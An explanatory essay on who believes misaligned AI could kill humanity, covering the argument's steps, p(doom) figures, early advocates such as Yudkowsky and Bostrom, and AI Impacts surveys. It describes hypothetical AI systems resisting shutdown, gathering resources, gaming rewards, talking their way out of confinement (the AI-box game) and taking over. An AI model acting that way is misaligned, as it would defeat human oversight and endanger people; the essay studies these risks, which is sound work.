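# Who believes misaligned AI could kill humanity, and how they have tried to tell the public

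## What the claim says and what it means to hold it

Some people who study artificial intelligence believe that an advanced AI system could kill every human without anyone wanting it to. They worry about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Most are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, although some versions of the argument don't require AI that capable. The claim belongs to the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

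Put plainly, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems may come to exceed humans at the things that give humans their power, such as science, planning and persuasion.
2. The goals these systems end up with may not be the ones their makers intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.
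4. People would then be in the way, and they could lose the resulting contest and die.

The claim doesn't assume that the AI would hate anyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the subject for two decades, makes this point in its statement *The Problem*. The statement compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site, toward which the builders have no ill will.

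Each step can also be true in a mild form that threatens nobody, so it matters how strong each step has to be. According to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, whether the argument succeeds depends on how far the AI's goals differ from ours, how much smarter it is, and how easily it could cause destruction.

### What each step assumes

MIRI expects AI to pass human level rather than settle near it. It points to the game of Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest, and to hardware, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It also expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, which then speeds it up further. The argument from Go assumes that the pattern in games carries over to science and strategy. Carlsmith (2021),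 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires only that AI systems can make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power. Even such systems might not arrive if narrow tools that do no planning of their own turn out to be good enough for most work, which he gives a 20% chance.

The step about goals rests on how developers make these systems. They train a system until its behaviour scores well rather than writing its goals in, and it may learn to aim at something other than what they were scoring. In one small example, an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants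 but produced a liking for sugar and fat.

The argument needs goals that are badly wrong in a way that tests do not catch. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would endanger no one. He also doubts that capable systems would follow instructions so literally that they killed people. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine itself a superintelligence charged with curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. MIRI's answer is that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes, and can behave well only as long as that is to its advantage. Thorstad's experiment is evidence against the old worry that an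 AI would carry out requests too literally. It is much weaker evidence against MIRI's position, because MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give an AI the goals they choose, and expects training to produce goals nobody asked for.

The step from having the wrong goals to seeking power is called **instrumental convergence**, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. Carlsmith lists several, drawn from earlier writers: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, getting smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. In a rudimentary case he cites, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to seize the blocks and ramps.

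Most of the philosophical dispute is about this step. Thorstad splits it into three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help an agent reach most goals.
- Agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity.

He agrees that power is useful but denies that the rest follows. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith had considered a similar objection. He argues that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and that human restraint owes a good deal to living among equals who can push back. Carlsmith also concedes that instrumental convergence is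 an empirical claim, and that training might produce planners that never consider seizing power.

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. In a 2021 paper that Thorstad examines at length, Alexander Turner and colleagues take an agent that assigns a value to each state it could end up in, then shuffle those values among the states. Shutdown is a single state, while staying on can lead to many, so under most shufflings the highest value lands on one of those other states and the best policy is to avoid shutdown. In Thorstad's illustration, an agent values eight states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), with shutdown first, so it prefers to switch itself off. If the 3 is swapped with the last number, the agent prefers to stay on.

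Thorstad replies that counting shufflings does not tell us how probable each one is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values gives a shuffling that counts equally, but it was never as likely to describe him. This seems right, and it means that how much power a system would seek depends on which goals training actually produces, which the theorem does not cover.

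To explain how humanity could lose a contest with AI, MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do. They would do roughly two hundred years of thinking a week, although experiments would slow them down. Such a system might use up the matter and energy that people live on. It might remove people as rivals, since they could build a second superintelligence with other goals. Or its industry might make the planet too hot and dirty to live on. All this assumes that nobody notices and corrects the problem while it is still small. Carlsmith expects warning shots, and estimates a 40% chance that a trillion dollars' worth of damage would grow into the loss of all human control.

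It also assumes that losing to an AI means dying. Some people who take the danger very seriously doubt this. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the victorious AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about us even very slightly might therefore keep us alive, unless it were in a great hurry or racing other AIs.

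### Three neighbouring claims

The claim excludes deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help, because the AI in such cases does what its user intends. Carlsmith's estimate also leaves these cases out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives misuse and loss of control as two broad routes to catastrophe, and pollsters have found fear of misuse among the public too.

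Misaligned AI can also do ordinary harm. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. People might die, but the system does not try to acquire more computers or stop the engineers from overruling it, so it poses no threat to humanity as a whole.

The claim hardest to separate from extinction is that humans could survive but permanently lose control over their future, which writers on this subject call **disempowerment**. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, would disempower humanity whether or not anyone died. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI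 takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that Christiano meant a world where AI systems are in charge and human opponents are as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. Carlsmith's argument likewise ends in "existential catastrophe", which some people could survive. The 2026 survey of safety leaders combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question.

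### What a p(doom) figure can mean

People who discuss this risk often summarize their view as a **p(doom)**, their stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Axios lists a few. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anybody who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". MIRI also quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and then, in April 2024, more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no timeframe.

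Two people's estimates of p(doom) may differ because they are answering different questions, as well as because they are guessing. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or loss of control, with or without a deadline. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post that urges people to drop the term, lists several possible meanings, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives, if it does. Someone who expects superintelligence to be deadly but very far off would give a low number for the first of these and a high one for the last.

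Christiano's figures from a single week of November 2026 differ in the event, time span and conditions they cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his one-year estimate. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the same 10% for one year, and near 50% over three years if the AI labs take no proactive steps. Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's odds as 1 in 3 that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. That last figure is about capability rather than takeover, since a system able to overthrow a government might never try.

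| Whose estimate | Figure | Outcome | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Constantin | about 10% | AI takeover | next year | none stated |
| Christiano, in EconoTimes | near 50% | AI takeover | within three years | labs take no proactive steps |
| Christiano, in Patel | 1 in 3 | AI able to overthrow the government exists | within a year | no slowing down |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | over 10% | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | none |
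| MIRI's research leadership | over 90% | extinction | no date | no aggressive policy response soon |

Conditions alone can double a number. Carlsmith reached his original estimate, in 2021, by giving odds to six premises, each on the supposition that the ones before it held:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The first two figures, 65% and 80%, are his odds that powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070 and that people have strong incentives to build them. If both are true, the remaining four multiply to about 10%. He was unsure of all these estimates, and using low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%. Restating the question this way brings him somewhat closer to MIRI, but most of the gap remains and reflects real disagreement.

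For a worked case, take the comments under the 2026 survey. One commenter put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with a colleague's view of what would follow. The colleague's view is in the Redwood Research notes, which put human extinction, given a takeover, at around 25%. Most of that comes from the AI's industrial expansion (15%), with smaller amounts for killing in the course of the takeover and for an AI that actively wants people dead. Multiply:

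0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%

So someone can put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three and the chance of extinction at less than one in ten. The colleague's 9% covers any extinction that a takeover this decade causes within the following 300 years, so it is not the chance that everyone is dead in ten years. The same notes estimate that a takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation, which makes the overall expected share 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5%. The commenter could fairly give his p(doom) as 35%, 17.5% or 9%.

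### Four ways of holding the view

Someone who "believes AI could kill everyone" may think only that it is possible. This is a weak claim, and even sceptics can accept it. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which does not prove that there is none. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic, calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which still leaves some chance of it.

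A firmer believer gives the outcome a probability of at least 10%. The threshold is arbitrary, but many published estimates fall near it, and few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Carlsmith's estimate passed 10% between April 2021 and May 2022, though it was for existential catastrophe rather than extinction, and he still thought a good outcome more likely than not. MIRI's leaders hold a stronger view, that extinction is likely unless governments step in.

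How people act on the belief is a poor guide to the probability they assign it. Carlsmith thought the issue serious at 5%. According to a remark in the Redwood Research notes, raising an estimate of expected deaths from 25% to 90% probably shouldn't change what a person does by much, since a takeover would be terrible either way. Christiano wants the labs to stop their work on better algorithms right now and has also joined the board of the foundation attached to one of them, but others who give the same odds might do neither.

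The evidence on who believes the claim doesn't measure these attitudes equally well. Surveys of researchers collect percentages, so they can distinguish an estimate of 1% from one of 50%, provided the question specifies the outcome and the date. Opinion polls more often measure whether people are worried, or whether they think the outcome is possible. Open letters, protests and resignations show who was willing to act publicly, but someone with a p(doom) of 2% could sign the same statement about extinction as someone with a p(doom) of 90%.

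## The first advocates and their essays, fiction and books, 2000 to 2016

Some of the people behind the first computers already expected machines to surpass humans. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of computation, thought that once machines began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should then expect them to take control. The sceptical article *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) points out that he called the prospect "remote" and said it could take up to a thousand years.

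Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), was more worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that a machine acting faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone sees a reason to switch it off. He also feared that machines would take their instructions literally. He retold a story in which a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200, and a factory official brings him the money as consolation for his son's death in the machinery. His own example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum output, making bottles nobody will buy, until its owner goes bankrupt.

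I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, described the process that later writers called recursive self-improvement. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which would end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". In 1965 he called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote this line usually leave out the condition. He also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good took back the 1965 paper's opening claim, that human survival depended on building the machine early. Good now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition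 would keep anyone from stopping. This looks more like a change in the odds he gave than the U-turn Barrat calls it, since Good had named extermination as a possible outcome almost forty years earlier. Good was wrong about the timing. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes him as thinking the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century.

### A small institute and its readers

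Unlike these men, Eliezer Yudkowsky built an organisation around the danger, although he started out wanting to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. In 2000, aged 20, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs who paid for its early work. The investor Peter Thiel also gave money early on, according to a summary of the podcast *The Last Invention*. The "singularity" meant the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that such a machine might well kill everyone unless someone first worked out how to make it "friendly". The institute has been called MIRI since 2013.

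Yudkowsky never went to college and had no standing in the field he was criticising. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed him in 2008, and it went badly because Horgan took him for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the singularity. The name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute probably added to the confusion. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan later described him as stubbornly original, with "the arrogance of the autodidact".

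The group was tiny. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out the institute's case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose title page listed two people under the institute's name and three as visiting fellows. They admitted their group was too small to do the necessary research and hoped to get others started through an annual conference, fellowships and more papers.

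Most of the wider following came through LessWrong, a web forum about clear thinking that Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its readers were largely amateurs, and some had come to the subject without knowing its history. One post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, remarks on how much of the forum's argument Wiener had already made in 1960.

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, a blog post from September 2026, Goedecke writes that these advocates spent two decades explaining what they believed and why, beginning when it was "complete science fiction to talk about AI at all". He takes this as proof that they were sincere, and it is hard to see what else would explain it. He is replying to people who still suspect that the AI companies made up the danger to advertise their products or raise their share price.

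### What Yudkowsky could not get across

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought an AI would have to turn against humanity before it could do any harm. In a section of their 2010 paper headed "Indifference, Not Malice", Yudkowsky and colleagues mocked the "robot rebellion" of science fiction, in which machines resent their low rank as an ape might. They explained that an AI could harm people simply because it had other uses for the resources people live on, an explanation MIRI still gives.

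In a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people misunderstand AI because humans evolved to predict other humans by putting themselves in their place, and do the same with anything that seems intelligent. He gave the example of old science fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably gave the insect human desires without considering what an insect would want.

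For better evidence he turned to a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. They gave people stories about God or about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they slipped into describing a being that was in one place and did one thing at a time. They did this less for the computer than for God, but still a lot. So people picture a mind as humanlike even after hearing that it isn't. The experiment doesn't show whether this error makes people more or less afraid of a machine, since someone who imagines a human inside it might expect either a tyrant or a loyal servant.

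Yudkowsky wanted readers to see humanity as a dot on a huge map of possible minds, where two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person and a petunia do. Some parts of this picture have held up better than others. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and Goedecke finds them "a lot more human-like" than the alien minds of the early scenarios, though MIRI's doubts about ethics tests apply here too.

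He also thought people underrated intelligence. The word made them think of a professor with a high IQ, so it seemed sensible to say that intelligence is no match for a gun. He asked them to compare humans with mice instead, since humans needed intelligence to invent guns.

Above all, he argued that safety doesn't come by default. He compared researchers who expected a friendly AI to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but could not explain why their recipe should turn lead into it. He wrote that lacking a method for making AI friendly need not be fatal if you know that you lack one, but that catastrophe would come from wrongly believing you had succeeded.

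His example of alchemy was the early enthusiasm for neural networks, and the 2010 paper suggested that AI needed new ideas in software more than faster hardware. Today's systems came from neural networks running on vast amounts of hardware, so he misjudged the method. But he also feared that researchers would pile up working techniques without deeply understanding the result, which describes the field today fairly well.

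Little of this got through even to the economist Bryan Caplan, who engaged with it. Yudkowsky listed the steps of his argument and asked which one Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first step too "jargony" to know whether he agreed. He assumed its statements all meant roughly the same thing, but they differ. One is that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal, and another is that knowing what is right need not make an agent want to do it.

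### Paperclips, a box and a million words

Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom also tried more vivid illustrations. The most famous is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom used in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to show that an AI need not have humanlike motives. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would fight any attempt to change that goal. In his version, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing its goals, and the machine turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Few people have strong feelings about paperclips, so a listener couldn't blame the disaster on an evil purpose. At the time, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed as soon as possible, though "with great care", partly because it could protect people from other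 dangers.

The choice of object made the story memorable but also made it sound silly. A 2016 *Economist* article, reposted by Innovation Toronto as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, said that as doomsday scenarios go, it "does not sound terribly frightening", but granted that it had a serious point.

Many people also took the wrong lesson from the paperclip example. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, they pictured an AI that was told to make paperclips and obeyed too well, and concluded that we should word our requests carefully. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose developers try to give it one goal, but it ends up with a different one internally that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The forum renamed the example "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for.

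The difference matters because a machine that understands what people mean, as GPT-4o did in Thorstad's test, is evidence against the first version but not the second. Readers are not entirely to blame, since Bostrom himself warned in his paper that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. The new name has not caught on much, and Goedecke still writes of Bostrom's "famous paperclip example".

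Yudkowsky used the AI-box role-play to answer people who suggested keeping a dangerous AI on a sealed computer, where it could only talk. He thought it would talk its keeper into letting it out. When someone said that no words could make him do that, Yudkowsky offered him a bet. They would chat by text for at least two hours, with Yudkowsky as the AI and the doubter as a gatekeeper who could keep saying no. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him. Yudkowsky records on his page about the game that Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and that both let him out.

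The players could reveal only the result. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that anyone who read a transcript would just say it wouldn't have convinced them. The secrecy gave the game its mystique, but it also ruined its value as evidence. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky quotes a stranger on another forum who suspected that the tests were fake or that Yudkowsky had "creepy mind-control powers". RationalWiki, a site hostile to pseudoscience, objects in *AI-box experiment* that hiding the records is unscientific. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal", but Bostrom's 2003 paper cites them as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out.

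Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. His three wins in five games suggest that people can be wrong about what could persuade them, but they are very weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

Yudkowsky's longest effort was the Sequences, a series of blog posts of more than a million words. He had concluded that people would not follow the argument about AI until they reasoned better in general, so he wrote about probability, evolution and how people fool themselves. From 2010 to 2015 he also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 122-chapter fan novel whose hero applies the scientific method to magic. He used it to teach the same habits of thought to people who would not have read an essay on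 AI. But the novel has very little to do with AI on its surface, so a reader could finish it without learning what Yudkowsky feared.

The Sequences were too long, and Goedecke says he is one of the few people to have read them all. He also spent years on LessWrong, yet he still finds the idea of extinction by AI "too silly to credit", though he calls himself conflicted. An essay from the same circle first made him want to work in AI.

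Others may have drawn the same conclusion with larger consequences. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the writer Ben Landau-Taylor credits Yudkowsky's predictions with inspiring Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create the AI labs. The reasoning may have been that if the first superintelligence can stop every other from appearing, anyone who trusts themselves to build a safe one has reason to build it first. Landau-Taylor does not show how much this idea mattered compared with money and curiosity, but if he is even partly right, Yudkowsky's warnings backfired far more seriously than any others.

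### From Oxford to Puerto Rico

By 2014 the argument had already reached universities. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discusses Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer by Oxford University Press, brought the argument to a general audience. It opens with a fable about sparrows who set out to raise an owl as their servant before they have worked out how to tame one. Its other examples include a machine that covers the planet with factories to calculate pi. Most of the ideas were a decade old, but Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. Bostrom, an Oxford professor, was also easier to take seriously than Yudkowsky, a self-taught blogger. Bostrom's tone had darkened since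 2003, and he now compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

Famous people then repeated the claim in a sentence or two. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in a British newspaper that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction could be our worst mistake ever. Musk recommended Bostrom's book that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In 2015 Altman, who co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year, said AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but there would be great companies in the meantime. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* points out that a listener could only dismiss him as unserious or take him at his word and wonder what to do.

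Russell was the only established AI researcher among them, and the warnings irritated many of his colleagues. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng recalls the warnings from Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates and says that the later wave of fear has "buy-in from prominent scientists". Such warnings had much less support from prominent scientists in 2014, as the first surveys of AI researchers would confirm.

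The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had just co-founded, set out to win over AI researchers. In January 2015 it brought them together with people worried about AI at a meeting in Puerto Rico, closed to journalists, and then published an open letter in favor of more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter emphasized possible benefits, such as an end to disease and poverty, but referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction. A longer attached document did raise the loss of control over superintelligent systems, among many nearer concerns such as legal liability for self-driving cars.

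Thousands of people signed the letter, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants. The letter made the subject respectable, but it was hardly written to convey that AI might kill everyone. A signature therefore doesn't show what the signer thought of that claim, and even Yann LeCun, who was skeptical of it, signed.

Picture editors kept illustrating the subject with the Terminator, even when the wording was mild. Tegmark's institute listed the armed, evil-looking robot as a common myth, objecting that such pictures make people worry about malice and metal bodies, when a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection. Landau-Taylor suggests another reason the pictures hurt. Stories of robot uprisings go back to a 1920 play, so the idea of dangerous machines was not new. The advocates were trying to add the claim that this idea was scientifically respectable, and a picture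 from a film immediately undermined that. They have not been entirely consistent in rejecting the image, since Goedecke's list of ways that believers think an AI might kill everyone includes taking over robots "like in Terminator", though he ranks it below engineered viruses and nuclear war.

### Is it a secular apocalypse?

Many critics see these ideas as an old religious story retold in technical terms. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a dream in which technology mends a broken world, extends life and frees the mind from the body. The singularity is the day of judgement in this story, and optimists expect it to bring abundance while doomers expect ruin. The early texts give her reading some support. In 2003, for example, Bostrom expected superintelligence to end ageing and revive people whose bodies had been frozen after death.

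Landau-Taylor thinks the religious parallel is loose, because Christian millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. He dates the fear of destruction by technology to the years after the First World War. In the early 1930s the British statesman Stanley Baldwin told parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations expected the same from radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. In Landau-Taylor's account, intellectuals first show that some disaster is possible in principle. Some of them then describe a vivid version of it, a decade or two away, based on much looser assumptions. Journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

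The usual reply is that a belief can look like a religion and still be true. The resemblance may explain why people find the story gripping, but it isn't evidence of what an AI would do. Landau-Taylor accepts this, and writes that each prediction should be assessed on its technical merits and that technology's destructive power does grow over time. Thomas (2026), in *Where will AI strike first?*, adds that for thousands of years humans had no way to destroy themselves, so it used to be reasonable to call the fear overwrought.

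The record of failed predictions should count for something, but for less than it seems to. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so we could only ever have a list of failures. Predictions of collapse short of extinction could have come true and left many witnesses, so their failure still counts against them. Yet some of them failed partly because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself notes that most wealthy countries forced industry to clean up in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

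The label hurts advocates whether or not it is fair. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* observes that the media now use the word so often, about the climate and pandemics as well as AI, that readers may dismiss it as hyperbole.

Landau-Taylor's best point is about the leap from "possible" to "soon". It applies to Good, who expected his machine before 2000. It is less fair to Yudkowsky's early work, which Landau-Taylor describes as predicting the "imminent creation" of superintelligence. The 2010 paper says that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within the next few decades. It also says it does not predict whether things would go well or badly, since intervening would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, wrote that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he expected it soon.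 In 2025, when he and Nate Soares published their book on the subject, he still refused to name a year.

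## Surveys of AI researchers and the 5% figure

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported the result in November and took it as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But researchers can want a slower pace because they fear for jobs or elections, so the result doesn't show how many think AI could kill everyone.

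AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking them for probabilities, and the often repeated figure of 5% comes from these surveys. It has published results from three of them, and the latest date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for something newer, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the 2024 results were due soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods also lists them as "coming soon".

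### Before ChatGPT

Some people feared superintelligence and others dismissed it as science fiction, but nobody knew how common either view was. In 2012 and 2013, before his book made the subject famous, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached human level, and saw about a one in three chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. An outcome can be bad without killing anyone, so this figure is not a p(doom). It also depended on which four groups were surveyed.

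In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, rather than a hand-picked group. It asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate how good or bad that would be for humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. The 5% figure dates from this first survey, but the resulting paper's abstract covered only the forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones. Those forecasts are probably why the paper was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

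For its next survey, in 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences the year before, and 738 replied. This time it also asked directly about extinction, but it put each of the new questions to only about 150 people, which made the results easy to criticize.

### What the 2023 survey asked

In 2023 AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published the year before at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459. It first offered $50 each to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so it offered the money to everyone. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Stewart and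 colleagues, who reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), believed this was the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

A random draw decided which of three questions about extinction each person got. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the deadline:

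- The general wording gave the cause as "future AI advances".
- The control wording gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The deadline wording repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years".

Nearly everyone also got the broader question from 2016, in which they divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median | Mean | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean |
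|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control wording | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Deadline wording | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on which of the three extinction questions they got. The share was highest for the question about human inability to control AI, the only one with a median answer of 10%. On the broader question, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. If giving at least 10% makes someone a firm believer, about four in ten of these researchers were firm believers, although the outcome they were judging included disempowerment as well as death.

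The control wording comes closest to the claim about misaligned AI, since the general wording also covers deliberate misuse. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Yet the people who got the control wording gave answers 3.2 points higher on average, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups this large (the standard error is about 1.2 points). This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording. Perhaps mentioning control made the outcome easier to picture, or perhaps some people assumed that humans had already lost control.

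The broader question shows another framing effect. "Extremely bad" outcomes ought to include extinction and anything close to it, but respondents gave them a mean probability of only 9%. Presumably they kept the worst outcome small because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

Adding the 100-year limit made little difference to the answers. Either the people who fear this outcome expect it within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit. Answers also barely changed between 2022 and 2023, although respondents came to expect advanced AI much sooner. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

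### Why "researchers think there is a 5% chance" is misleading

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the January 2024 headlines about the survey were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. IT Brew (2024) called the figure "an average estimate of 5%". But 5% is the median, the middle answer when all are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean, which people usually call the average, was 16.2%.

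Ten invented answers, in percent, show how the two can be so far apart:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5. The ten answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3. The two most worried people account for 120 of those 163 points, but the median doesn't reflect how high their answers are. The median would still be 5 if the four highest answers were all 100, which would raise the mean to 41.3, or all 6, which would lower it to 3.7. A median of 5% could therefore come from a group in which four in ten people are certain of catastrophe, or from one in which nobody's answer is above 6%.

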